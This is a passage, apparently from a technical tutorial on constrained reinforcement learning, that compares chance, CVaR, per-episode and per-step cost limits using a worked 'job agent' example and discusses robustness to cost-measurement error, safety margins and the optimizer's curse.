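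$$C^2 = \sum_t \big(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\big) ,$$

and the method adds the running total to the state. This changes what happens after a violation. For the running robot with 26 costly steps behind it, another one is free under a chance constraint. Here it adds 1 + 2 × 26 = 53 to the square of the episode's cost.

The table compares this condition with other ways to enforce the 5% limit in the job example. The last row uses only the mean. By Markov's inequality, if the average cost is at most 0.25, then at most 5% of jobs cost more than 5.

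| Condition | Shortcuts the agent takes | Average reward | Jobs above 5 | Jobs at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance constraint itself | All A and B; harsher C on 5% of jobs | 3.55 | 5% | 5% |
| Average excess over 5 at most 0.75 | All A and B; ordinary C on 5% of jobs | 3.50 | 5% | None |
| Cantelli condition | B on 14% of jobs | 0.43 | None | None |
| Average cost at most 0.25 | Ordinary C on 1.25% of jobs | 0.50 | 1.25% | None |

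The Cantelli condition rules out severe violations almost completely, since even an agent that did every other job safely could take the harsher shortcut on only one job in about 30,000. But it is so strict that it also rejects harmless policies. For example, a policy that takes every shortcut on A and B and does C safely never has a cost above 3, but the condition rejects it because Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.6% on the chance of reaching 5. The condition would reject fewer harmless policies if the threshold were further above ordinary costs.

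A policy that truly satisfies the condition also satisfies the chance constraint, whatever the shape of the cost distribution, but training doesn't guarantee such a policy. Each update keeps the new policy close to the last one, and for bounded costs Tangri and Calliess give a bound on how far a single update can violate the condition. The bound leaves out sampling error and grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, so it gives no protection in their own experiments, which use undiscounted costs. When no nearby policy satisfies the condition, the method takes a step that reduces the violation, but the policy may still be outside the limit after that step.

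## Do limits on the worst cases, or on every case, do better?

Under the chance constraint, the job agent faced no extra penalty for choosing a cost of 200 over a cost of 20. To account for severity, a designer can limit *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of cases. People in finance also call it mean shortfall or tail VaR.

Ten episodes with costs of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20 have an average cost of 4. With α = 20%, the worst cases are the 8 and the 20, so CVaR is their average, 14. Value at risk is 5, because two episodes in ten cost more than that. If the last episode costs 200 instead of 20, value at risk is still 5 but CVaR rises to 104.

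With α = 25%, the worst share is two and a half episodes, so the episode that costs 5 gets half weight and CVaR is (20 + 8 + 2.5)/2.5 = 12.2. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of value at risk and the losses beyond it. A simpler definition, the average of all costs at or above value at risk, gives 11 here. The two definitions agree when cost varies smoothly. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) points out that they can differ a lot when many cases share the same cost, which is common in models built from scenarios or finite samples.

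### A formula with a movable threshold

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that finds value at risk and optimizes CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t\ \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t,\ 0)\big] \Big\} .$$

For the ten episodes and α = 20%, the calculation looks like this:

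| Threshold t | Average excess over t | Excess divided by 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 9 | 14 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by the share of cases above t, divided by α. So the total falls while more than α of the cases are above t and rises once fewer are. It is lowest when t equals the value at risk, and in this example any t between 5 and 8 gives the same minimum.

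CVaR is never smaller than value at risk (VaR), so a portfolio with a low CVaR also has a low VaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note. If the worst 5% of jobs cost at most 5 on average, then at most 5% of jobs cost more than 5. So every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint from the previous section.

The formula also turns a CVaR limit into a familiar kind of budget. A policy has a CVaR of at most d if, for some t,

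$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t,\ 0)\big] \le \alpha\,(d - t) .$$

For a fixed t, this is a budget on the average excess over t. It resembles the cap on expected shortfall that Basak and Shapiro proposed, except that the optimizer may choose both t and the policy.

### The job agent when the worst 5% may average 5

Suppose the worst 5% of jobs may have an average cost of at most 5. The best threshold is t = 3. Shortcuts on kinds A and B then don't count against the limit, and the average excess over 3 can be at most 0.05 × (5 − 3) = 0.1. An ordinary shortcut on kind C has an excess of 17, so the agent can take it on 0.1/17 = 0.59% of all jobs, or one in 170. Among 170 jobs, the worst 5% are 8.5 jobs, one with a cost of 20 and the rest with a cost of 3, so their average cost is exactly 5.

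The average reward is 1.74 and the average cost is 2.22. Other thresholds give lower rewards. At t = 2, shortcuts on kind B use up the allowance, and the reward is 1.05. At t = 4, the allowance covers fewer shortcuts on kind C, and the reward is 1.63.

The harsher shortcut has an excess of 197, so it uses 11.6 times as much of the allowance as the ordinary one for a reward of 41 instead of 40. The agent would prefer it only if its reward were more than 463. Under the average budget of 2.3, a harsher shortcut with a reward of 450 took the whole budget, but here the agent would still prefer the ordinary one. A CVaR limit makes costs of 200 rare but does not forbid them. Even if every other job cost nothing, at most 0.05 × 5/200 of jobs, or one in 800, could cost that much.

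The agent still uses the whole limit. For a fixed t, the excess is an ordinary average cost, so the mixing argument behind the boundary theorem works here too.

Within the worst 5% of jobs, the agent can distribute the cost as it likes, just as it can over all jobs under an average budget. Krokhmal and colleagues suggest shaping the distribution with several CVaR limits, each covering a different share of the worst cases. If the average cost of the worst 0.5% of jobs is also limited to 10, the agent can take the shortcut on kind C in only 0.21% of jobs, and its reward falls to 1.58.

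With the simpler definition, the agent could take the ordinary shortcut on kind C jobs making up 4% of all jobs, almost seven times as many. This is because all the kind B jobs, with their cost of 3, would count towards the tail and lower its average.

### The price depends on the cost so far

Suppose an episode has many steps, t is 10, and each unit of cost beyond t carries a penalty of λ/α = 2. An action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 is worth taking while the episode's total cost is below 10, because it incurs no penalty, but not afterwards. The best action therefore depends on the total cost so far. This is also true under a chance constraint, but there further cost carries no penalty once the episode has exceeded the limit.

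According to *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), Chow and colleagues (2017) added a variable to the state to track the CVaR calculation, then trained with a multiplier. Many later methods leave out this variable and use an approximation.

### Learning the distribution of cost

An ordinary Lagrangian method uses a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the average future cost from each state and action. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a critic that estimates the probability distribution of future cost. WCSAC stands for worst-case soft actor-critic, and soft actor-critic is a standard training algorithm that also rewards the agent for acting randomly.

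In the paper's motivating example, an agent takes two steps, and at each it can move, for reward 1 and cost 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. If it moves with probability 0.9 each time, its average cost is 1.8, which is within a limit of 1.95, but 81% of episodes cost 2 and exceed that limit. They exceed it by only 0.05, so the example shows that violations can be frequent, not that they can be severe. If the limit of 1.95 applied instead to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, at most 9.5% of episodes could cost 2.

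The first version of WCSAC assumes that the remaining cost follows a normal distribution with mean Q and variance V. CVaR then has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V} ,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 5%, this is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. Apart from using this estimate in place of the average cost, training follows the usual Lagrangian method.

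Few of the costs in the job example look normally distributed. The agent with the average budget of 2.3 has a standard deviation of 5.97, so the formula gives a CVaR of 14.6, while the true average of its worst 5% is 20. For an agent that takes every shortcut on A and B and does C safely, the formula gives 3.8, while the true value is 3. Using the approximation can therefore mean accepting a dangerous policy or rejecting a harmless one.

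A follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), added a version without this assumption. Its critic takes a fraction τ along with the state and action, and returns the cost that the rest of the episode stays below with probability τ. Averaging these costs over τ from 1 − α to 1 matches the exact definition of CVaR, because each part of the tail is weighted by its probability.

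They compared the two versions on a toy game in which an agency sends spies on missions. A riskier approach brings more information but leaves more traces, which count as the cost. In one variant every spy completes 100 missions, so total cost is close to normally distributed, and both versions kept CVaR within its limit. In the other, spies who have learned too little after five missions retire early, so the distribution of total cost has two peaks. There, the normal version broke the limit for values of α below about 0.7, and by more as α fell. The other version stayed within the limit, but its CVaR was further below it as α fell.

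Both versions limit only the cost still to come. An agent that has already used 24 of its 25 units faces the same limit on the rest of the episode as one that has used none. Yang and colleagues' justification for treating every visited state as a starting state applies to episodes that are very long or heavily discounted. In a short episode with a fixed budget, the agent can learn a looser limit than the designer stated.

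### Few samples in the tail

Yang and colleagues chose a critic partly because estimating CVaR directly from sampled episodes takes too much computation when episodes are long. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) adds that sampling methods can become less accurate when the state has many dimensions.

Such estimates are noisy even for the job agent, which makes only one decision per episode. Suppose it follows the best policy for the CVaR limit, with a true tail average of exactly 5, and the trainer estimates that average from the worst five of 100 jobs. In 55% of such batches no job costs 20, and the measured tail average is 3. In 33% one job does, and the average is 6.4. In the remaining 12% at least two do, and the average is at least 9.8. So the multiplier falls after most batches and jumps after the others, although the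 policy has not changed.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, update the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes, and show that this gives a stronger signal of violation than the average does. For example, the average cost of the job agent with the average budget of 2.3 does not exceed that budget, but its worst 5% exceed it by 17.7. The stronger signal is not necessarily less noisy, because the tail average depends on only a few episodes. Their method also uses a critic that learns the distribution of cost.

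### Certainty equivalents and an incomplete duality result

CVaR belongs to a larger family of risk measures, the *optimized certainty equivalents*, which all use a movable threshold. For a cost they have the form

$$\rho(C) = \min_t\ \big\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[\,g(C - t)\,] \big\} .$$

The function g sets how much an excess over the threshold counts. If g(u) is max(u, 0)/α, the measure is CVaR, and every unit beyond the threshold counts the same. That may be too lenient if one job with a cost of 200 is much worse than a dozen with a cost of 20 each. If g(u) is (e^{ku} − 1)/k, the measure is (1/k) log E[e^{kC}], and each further unit of cost counts for more than the one before.

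Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply the whole family to rewards, constraints or both. To keep the problem simple, they measure risk over steps rather than episodes. A 5% CVaR limit then applies to the worst 5% of the agent's steps, with discounting. Each step's contribution depends only on that step, so for a fixed t the problem is an ordinary CMDP with a modified cost, and the agent doesn't need to keep a running total.

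A CVaR limit on individual steps doesn't necessarily prevent bad episodes. Suppose a step costs 1 if a robot runs too fast and 0 otherwise, and the limit requires the worst 5% of steps to average at most 0.5. Then at most 2.5% of steps may be too fast, which is the same as limiting the average cost to 0.025. Without discounting, the robot could still run too fast throughout one episode in forty. A step-based CVaR limit adds something beyond a limit on the average only if costs vary by degree, as when cost measures speed itself.

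For each fixed t, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, so the zero-gap result of Paternain and colleagues applies as long as some policy has slack at that t. When t can vary, mixing two policies that each meet the limit can break it. Suppose one policy has a cost of exactly 5 on every job, and the other is the best policy found above, with a cost of 20 on one job in 170 and at most 3 on the rest. Both have a CVaR of exactly 5. If the agent flips a coin before each job to choose between them, half the jobs have a cost of 5 and one in 340 has a cost of 20, so the worst 5% of jobs have an average cost of 5.9. The mix exceeds the limit because one policy needs a threshold of 5 and the other a threshold of 3.

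So the mixing argument is not available when t is free. Lee and colleagues get around this by adding a second condition, that some policy has slack at each threshold in a range that includes the best one. Training can then fix t in an outer loop and search for the multiplier λ in an inner loop without a duality gap. Neural networks that are flexible enough add only a small gap, as they do for an average budget. Lee and colleagues leave open whether duality also holds without this condition and when the search for λ comes first.

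The algorithm moves t and λ by small steps and calls an ordinary reinforcement learning program to improve the policy in between. It provably approaches a point where small changes to t and λ bring no improvement, though that point may not be the best one. It also takes much more computation than a method for average cost, since each change to t or λ requires a new, nearly optimal policy.

### Comparing the whole batch with a safe pattern

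Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating the tail of the cost distribution in *SteinGate*. They consider a few rare episodes a poor basis for an estimate, particularly because the distribution shifts as the policy changes during training.

SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The designer specifies what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may exceed the budget, and how the costs of the rest should be distributed. By default, that distribution peaks at a fifth of the budget. After each batch, the *kernelized Stein discrepancy* measures how far the observed costs between zero and the budget are from the specified distribution. Computing it takes only the sampled costs and the slope of the distribution's log-density, so the method doesn't have to fit a curve to the data. SteinGate adds a penalty if too many episodes exceed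 the budget or too few have zero cost.

The result is an upper estimate of risk:

$$U = \text{risk under the pattern} + \text{weight} \times \text{distance from the pattern} .$$

If U is within the designer's risk limit, the next update optimizes reward alone; otherwise it only reduces cost, so no multiplier is needed to trade one off against the other. Chemingui and colleagues prove that, sampling error aside, U is a true upper bound if the weight is large enough, for any measure of risk that rises from 0 to 1 with the truncated cost.

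Truncation limits what the bound guarantees. With a budget of 5, job costs of 20 and 200 both become 1, so the test cannot distinguish the two shortcuts on kind C. Chemingui and colleagues accept this because they regard every episode over the budget as equally catastrophic. As long as the test passes, an agent that takes shortcuts on kind C gains by choosing the harsher one, as it would under a chance constraint. A cost-cutting update based on the full cost should remove the harsher shortcut first, but it happens only after the test fails.

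The distance for in-between costs also grows whether they are above or below the pattern. If most of them are well below it, the batch is safer than required but still raises U. This mismatch can keep the agent in its cost-cutting mode, and Chemingui and colleagues advise loosening the pattern if that mode persists.

### A limit on every episode

As α shrinks, a CVaR limit of 5 covers fewer jobs. The job agent can take the ordinary shortcut on kind C in 0.12% of jobs at α = 1%, and in 0.012% at α = 0.1%. As α approaches zero, CVaR becomes the highest possible cost, so no job may exceed 5.

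The agent then takes all the shortcuts on A and B and does every kind C job safely. Its average reward is 1.5, its average cost is 2.1 and its highest cost is 3, on the 30% of jobs that are of kind B. The limit has a slack of 2 because no option costs between 3 and 5. The mixing argument does not apply, since even one kind C shortcut in a million jobs would break the limit. Raising the limit from 5 to 19 would change nothing, but raising it to 20 would increase the average reward to 5.5.

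Sauté RL, developed by Sootla and colleagues, trains agents under a limit on the total cost of every episode. The name is short for "safety augmented". If costs are never negative, an episode's total stays within d exactly when its running total stays within d at every step, because a total that has passed d cannot come back. The method therefore gives the agent its remaining budget z as part of the state:

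$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

Dividing by the discount factor γ accounts for the lower weight of later costs, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. Without discounting, the agent only subtracts each cost from the budget. Whenever the remaining budget z is below zero, the agent receives a penalty −n in place of its reward. This removes the constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem.

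If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite score would stay within the limit with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that, if such a policy exists, the best one is also the best policy under a limit on every episode. With a finite penalty n, this holds only approximately. The penalty applies at each step after the budget has run out, so a violation near the end of an episode incurs less total penalty than one at the start, and the agent may accept it for enough reward. Setting n extremely high caused new violations in their tests, which they attribute to numerical problems because ordinary scores per step were between zero and one.

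An agent that sees its remaining budget can use most of it. A running robot allowed 25 steps above a set speed can run fast for the rest of the episode if it has used none by step 975, but must stay slow once it has used all 25. On a simulated double pendulum, an agent with the same penalty that could not see its remaining budget left much of the budget unused and did its task considerably worse. Because the budget is only a starting value, Sootla and colleagues could also train one policy on random budgets and change the limit afterwards.

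The agent must hold back when costs depend on chance. If an action usually has no cost but has a cost of 10 one time in a hundred, an agent with 9 units of its budget left must not take it. Many episodes therefore end with some of the budget unused, even under the best policy, because the bad outcome did not occur. If chance can push the total cost past d whatever the agent does, no policy meets the limit. Other drawbacks are that the state grows with the number of constraints, that Sootla and colleagues treat only one constraint, and that the agent can still violate the limit while it learns.

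### Why the multiplier can grow without bound

Lagrangian training could in principle enforce a limit on every job, because "no job above 5" is equivalent to a budget of zero on the average excess over 5. But excess is never negative, so no policy can have slack under this budget.

The multiplier λ falls only when the measured excess is below the limit, which is now impossible, so λ can never decrease. This does little harm in the jobs example. The ordinary shortcut on kind C earns 40 for an excess of 15, so the agent stops taking it once λ passes 2.67, and λ stays there. But if the agent keeps acting randomly some of the time, as most learners do, each accidental violation raises λ again.

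In other problems λ would have to grow forever even without accidents. An earlier example was to maximize x subject to x² ≤ 0. For a given λ, the best choice is x = 1/(2λ), which always exceeds the limit a little. With a step size of 0.1, λ reaches about 4 after a thousand rounds and about 42 after a million.

Slack prevents this. Suppose that some safe policy has reward R_s and a slack of s, and that the best feasible reward is R*. At the right multiplier, the ceiling on reward equals R*, and the safe policy's own score, R_s + λs, cannot be above it. So

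$$\lambda \le \frac{R^* - R_s}{s} .$$

For the jobs with an average budget of 2.3, doing them all safely earns a reward of 0 and leaves a slack of 2.3, so λ is at most 4.3/2.3 = 1.87. Its actual value is 1. The bound grows as the slack s shrinks, and there is no bound at s = 0. Lee and colleagues need slack for the same reason, and their condition fails in the job example at t = 5, where even the safest policy has no slack.

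A multiplier that is much too high makes the agent give up reward to avoid tiny risks, and it magnifies every error in the cost estimate. Sauté RL has no multiplier, but its designer still has to choose n. This is easier than choosing an ordinary penalty, because n only has to be large enough.

### A limit on every step

A limit can also apply to each step separately. Yang and colleagues describe SAC-Lagrangian (Ha and colleagues, 2020) as an earlier algorithm that does this, and they adapted it to limit the cost of a whole episode. If a step's cost depends only on the current state and action, and the agent knows that cost in advance, the agent can rule out actions whose cost exceeds the limit. It may also have to avoid states in which every action would exceed the limit, such as driving towards a wall too fast to stop.

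As with the radio transmitter's average and peak power, a limit on each step and a limit on the total do different jobs. Suppose the cost at each step is how many km/h a robot is above its set speed. A limit of 5 per step allows a total of 5,000 over 1,000 steps, while a limit of 25 on the episode's total allows the robot to be 25 km/h too fast in a single step.

The division into episodes matters in a similar way, because the budget resets with each episode. If the agent can split one task into two episodes, it can cause twice as much cost without exceeding the limit in either.

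### The five job agents compared

The table gives the best policy for the job example without a limit and under the four limits.

| Limit | Average reward | Average cost | Highest cost | Jobs at the highest cost | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.1 | 200 | 10% | Any shortcut that adds reward, at any cost |
| Average cost at most 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 20 | 10% | Cheap jobs make room for costly ones |
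| At most 5% of jobs above 5 | 3.55 | 12.1 | 200 | 5% | Cost above 5 is free once a job counts as a violation |
| Worst 5% average at most 5 | 1.74 | 2.22 | 20 | 0.59% | Cost up to 3 is free, and a rare job may cost far more than 5 |
| No job above 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 | 30% | Every job may cost up to 5 |

The rewards in the table alone don't show which type of limit is better, because the numbers 2.3 and 5 were chosen separately. An agent with a looser CVaR limit could earn more than one with a tight average budget. Comparing agents with similar average costs is more informative. Three of the agents have nearly the same average cost, between 2.1 and 2.3, but the one with the average budget earns more than twice as much as the other two.

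With a budget of exactly 2.1 on the average cost, the agent could earn 4.1 by taking the ordinary shortcut on every kind C job. The agent that may not exceed a cost of 5 on any job has the same average cost but earns 1.5. The limit on every job therefore lowers the reward by 2.6, and it replaces a cost of 20 on one job in ten with a cost of 2 or 3 on nine jobs in ten. This is worthwhile if a cost of 20 is a crash and a cost of 2 is a scratch. If the costs are litres of wasted fuel, the designer gives up most of the reward and saves no fuel.

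## What happens when costs or limits are measured with error?

The job agent with a cost limit of 5 on every job never exceeds 3. If the shortcut on kind B really cost 5 instead of 3, that agent would still be within its limit. The agent with an average budget of 2.3 has no margin for error because it uses its whole budget.

Suppose the ordinary shortcut on kind C costs 25 but is measured as 20. The agent still takes it on every kind C job, and the shortcut on a third of kind B jobs. Its measured average is 2.3, but its true average is 0.1 × 25 + 0.3 = 2.8, which is 22% over the budget. If the true cost were 15, the true average would be 1.8.

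### Why the boundary is fragile

A driver who keeps the speedometer at exactly 100 depends on it in the same way. If it is equally likely to read a little high or a little low, the car is speeding half the time. Slack lowers this probability quickly. For a normally distributed error, the probabilities are:

| Slack, in standard deviations of the error | Probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
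| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

An error in the limit has the same effect as an error in the cost, since only the difference between them matters.

A solution on several limits at once is more exposed to measurement error. The workshop's best plan, three chairs and one stool, uses up both the machine capacity and the demand for chairs. If the errors are independent and each true limit is equally likely to be slightly above or below the stated one, the plan breaks at least one limit with probability 3/4.

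The size of the overshoot depends on what the limit restricts. When the shortcut on kind C costs 25 instead of 20, the agent with the CVaR limit of 5 has a true tail average of 5.59, which is 12% over its limit, compared with 22% for the agent with the average budget. The agent with the chance constraint is unaffected, because a kind C shortcut counts as one violation either way. Errors near a threshold are worse. If no job may cost more than 20, the agent takes the ordinary shortcut on all kind C jobs, and if that shortcut's true cost is 1% higher than measured, one job in ten violates the limit.

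Random errors in single measurements do little harm when a budget applies to the average, because they cancel over many jobs. An error shared by every job of a kind doesn't cancel, such as when a sensor always misses part of the damage.

### Choosing the options that look cheap

An optimizer also makes errors worse by choosing among options according to their measured costs. Suppose kind C jobs offer several versions of the ordinary shortcut, each with a reward of 40 and a true cost of 20. The designer measures each version's cost once, getting 15 or 25 with equal probability. The agent uses the version with the lowest measured cost.

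If some version measures 15, kind C seems to use only 1.5 of the budget, so the agent uses the other 0.8 on kind B and its true average is 2.8. If every version measures 25, the agent takes the shortcut on 92% of kind C jobs, and its true average is 1.84. The measured average is 2.3 in both cases.

| Versions to choose from | Probability of exceeding the budget | True average cost, over all outcomes |
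|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.32 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.56 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.74 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2.80 |

Each measurement is right on average, and when there is only one version, its true cost is close to its measured cost on average. The bias comes from choosing among versions by their measured costs, and it grows with the number of versions.

The effect is better known for rewards. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if no estimate is biased. If three options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high.

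The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because errors then decide the choice less often. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart.

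*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) applies the argument to a cost budget. Even if every cost estimate is unbiased, the strategies that pass the test "estimated cost at most B" are disproportionately those with underestimated costs. So a strategy whose true cost exceeds B can pass the test and be recommended.

Training can add to the error. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), strong optimization moves a policy away from situations where its estimates are reliable, which gives the optimizer larger errors to exploit. Many methods therefore limit how far each new policy can move from a trusted one. But the strength of this limit doesn't directly indicate the level of risk, so engineers have to try many values and measure the risk of each.

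If the constraint itself is a model fitted to test results, it also matters where the model is wrong. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) distinguishes places where the model is stricter than the real constraint from places where it is more lenient. Strictness only rules out some good options, but leniency allows options that break the real limit. Because the optimizer usually ends up on the model's boundary, even slight leniency there is enough to cause a violation.

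Noise can also make an optimizer too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a simulated planner that had to reach a goal around a forbidden disc. Adding noise to the measured distances made the planner so cautious that it never reached the goal, probably because the noise made safe paths look unsafe and the planner put its constraints before the goal. With exact distances but a wrong internal model of its own speed, the planner reached the goal but broke its limits in three of five runs. This is one simulated task, so it shows only that the direction of the effect can vary.

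### Ninety linear programs

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examines how much small errors matter in practice, using 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs. Many of the coefficients are numbers such as 8.598819, which look like measurements or forecasts that nobody can know to seven digits.

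They treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in equations or were simple (fractions with denominators up to 100), and treated the rest as uncertain. They solved each problem with a commercial program, randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the original solution satisfied the new constraints.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2021) reports that in 13 of the 90 problems, the solution now violated some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those problems and reached 210,000% in one of them, PILOT4.

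The book gives another example from PILOT4, constraint 372, which requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.39. At the optimal solution, the sum is exactly 23.39. It consists of one positive term of about 104,958 and seven negative terms that add up to about −104,935. If the recorded value of every negative coefficient is 0.1% too small in magnitude, the true sum is 104.9 lower, which violates the constraint by about 450% of the required minimum.

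With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution broke the constraint in half of 1,000 draws, and by more than 150% in 18% of all draws. The book gives a mean violation of 125%, which by my arithmetic is the mean over only the draws that broke the constraint, since the mean over all draws would be about half as large. An earlier survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), gives the same figures for an error of 0.01%. That must be a mistake, because an error that small can lower the sum by at most 10.5.

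Constraint 372 is so sensitive to error because it limits a small difference between large amounts. A budget on costs that are never negative is much less sensitive, because if every cost is off by at most 0.1%, so is the total. Credits for very safe cases remove this protection. If an agent has 1,000 units of cost and 997.7 units of credit, its total is 2.3, and a 0.1% error in the costs alone changes that total by a whole unit.

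### The robust counterpart and its price

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's remedy is to replace the problem with its *robust counterpart*, which requires every constraint to hold for all data in an uncertainty set U. For the job agent with uncertain costs, this means

$$\sum_i p_i c_i x_i \le d \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } U .$$

Suppose the cost of the ordinary shortcut on kind C can be anything from 15 to 25. To stay within budget even at 25, the agent takes this shortcut on 92% of kind C jobs and does everything else safely. Its reward is 3.68 instead of 4.3. Bertsimas and Sim named this kind of loss in the title of *The Price of Robustness* (2004).

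In the NETLIB study, Ben-Tal and colleagues report that guarding against errors of up to 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem. The job agent loses 14%, but it guards against an error of 25% and has few alternatives. A program with a thousand variables may well have many plans that are almost equally good, including some that don't depend on a fragile difference.

In another example from the survey, protecting against errors worsens the result on paper by more. The task is to combine 40 antenna rings into an antenna that is sensitive in one range of directions and as insensitive as possible in most others. The best design on paper has an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018. With errors of 0.1% in the strength of each ring, its unwanted sensitivity was between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated antennas, while that of a robust design stayed below 0.066. This is more than three times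 worse than the optimum on paper, but nobody could build an antenna precisely enough to achieve 0.018.

The price also depends on how pessimistic the uncertainty set is. Suppose an agent's average cost comes from 100 kinds of job that contribute 0.02 each, and every contribution may be off by up to 25%. There are several ways to protect the budget:

- Assume that all 100 errors go the wrong way. The agent then has to keep 0.5 of its budget in reserve.
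- Treat the errors as independent and random. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add a multiple Ω of the standard deviation to the expected cost and require the result to be within the limit. With Ω = 5.24, the probability of a violation is below one in a million, and the reserve is only 0.15.
- Follow Bertsimas and Sim and choose how many costs can be at their worst at the same time. Allowing for 30 of the 100 also gives a reserve of 0.15.

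The smaller reserves depend on the errors partly canceling. If one faulty sensor makes every cost look 25% too low, only the first method gives enough protection. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend the second method only if there are strong reasons to believe the errors are random and rarely large.

Ben-Tal and colleagues raise another objection. To choose Ω, the designer needs to know how the true data vary given the measured data, but usually knows at most how measurements vary around the truth. Once the optimizer has selected options with low measured costs, these two distributions differ in the way the optimizer's curse describes.

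### Safety margins

A simpler remedy is to optimize against a lower limit than the real one. The gap is a safety margin, which process engineers at plants such as refineries call *back-off*. The most profitable operating point is often at a limit, such as the highest temperature a reactor can withstand, but the temperature fluctuates around its target, so engineers set the target below the limit.

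Suppose the limit is 200 °C, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the temperature may exceed the limit 5% of the time. The target has to be 1.64 standard deviations below the limit, at 196.7 °C. A better controller that halves the fluctuations also halves the margin, so the target can rise to 198.4 °C.

The multiplier λ is the reward lost per unit of margin. In the job example, λ is 1 for average budgets between 2.0 and 2.3, so lowering the budget from 2.3 to 2.0 reduces reward by 0.3. Below 2.0, λ is 2, so each further unit of margin reduces reward by 2.

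| Budget used in training | Average reward | True average if kind C costs 20 | True average if kind C costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.84 | 3.68 | 1.84 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

A margin of 0.46 covers the error and leads to the same policy as the robust counterpart, but a margin of 0.3 is too small.

The margin can also differ between options. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* makes it proportional to the estimated uncertainty of each strategy's cost. If two shortcuts both have a measured cost of 20, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 5, a margin of two standard deviations raises the first to 22 and the second to 30, so the agent prefers the one whose cost is estimated more precisely. This counteracts the selection effect, since large underestimates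 are most common where uncertainty is high.

Sometimes theory gives the size of the margin. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, consider an agent that cannot see the full state, such as a robot with a noisy camera. Ideally it would use everything it has seen so far, but that soon becomes unmanageable, so it remembers only the last l steps. Its calculated cost then differs from the true one by at most

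$$\delta(l) = \frac{2\,(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2} ,$$

if each step costs at most 1. Here κ measures how quickly new observations make old ones irrelevant, and γ is the discount factor. If the designer lowers the budget by δ(l), every policy that satisfies the lower budget in the simplified model also satisfies the real one. Lowering it by less earns more reward, but the violation can then be as large as the part of the margin that is missing.

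With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the margin for a memory of l steps is 200/2^l, while an episode's total discounted cost cannot exceed 10. A four-step memory would require a margin of 12.5, which is larger than any possible budget. The margin falls to 0.2 with ten steps and 0.006 with fifteen. But the number of possible memories grows as fast as the margin shrinks, which makes the learning problem larger.

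### Margins that shrink during learning

An agent's cost estimates improve with experience, so a fixed margin is either too small early in training or gives up more reward than necessary later. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, use a margin that starts large and shrinks. Their method, FlexDOME, adds this margin to Lagrangian training with regularization, which keeps the policy from oscillating across the margin.

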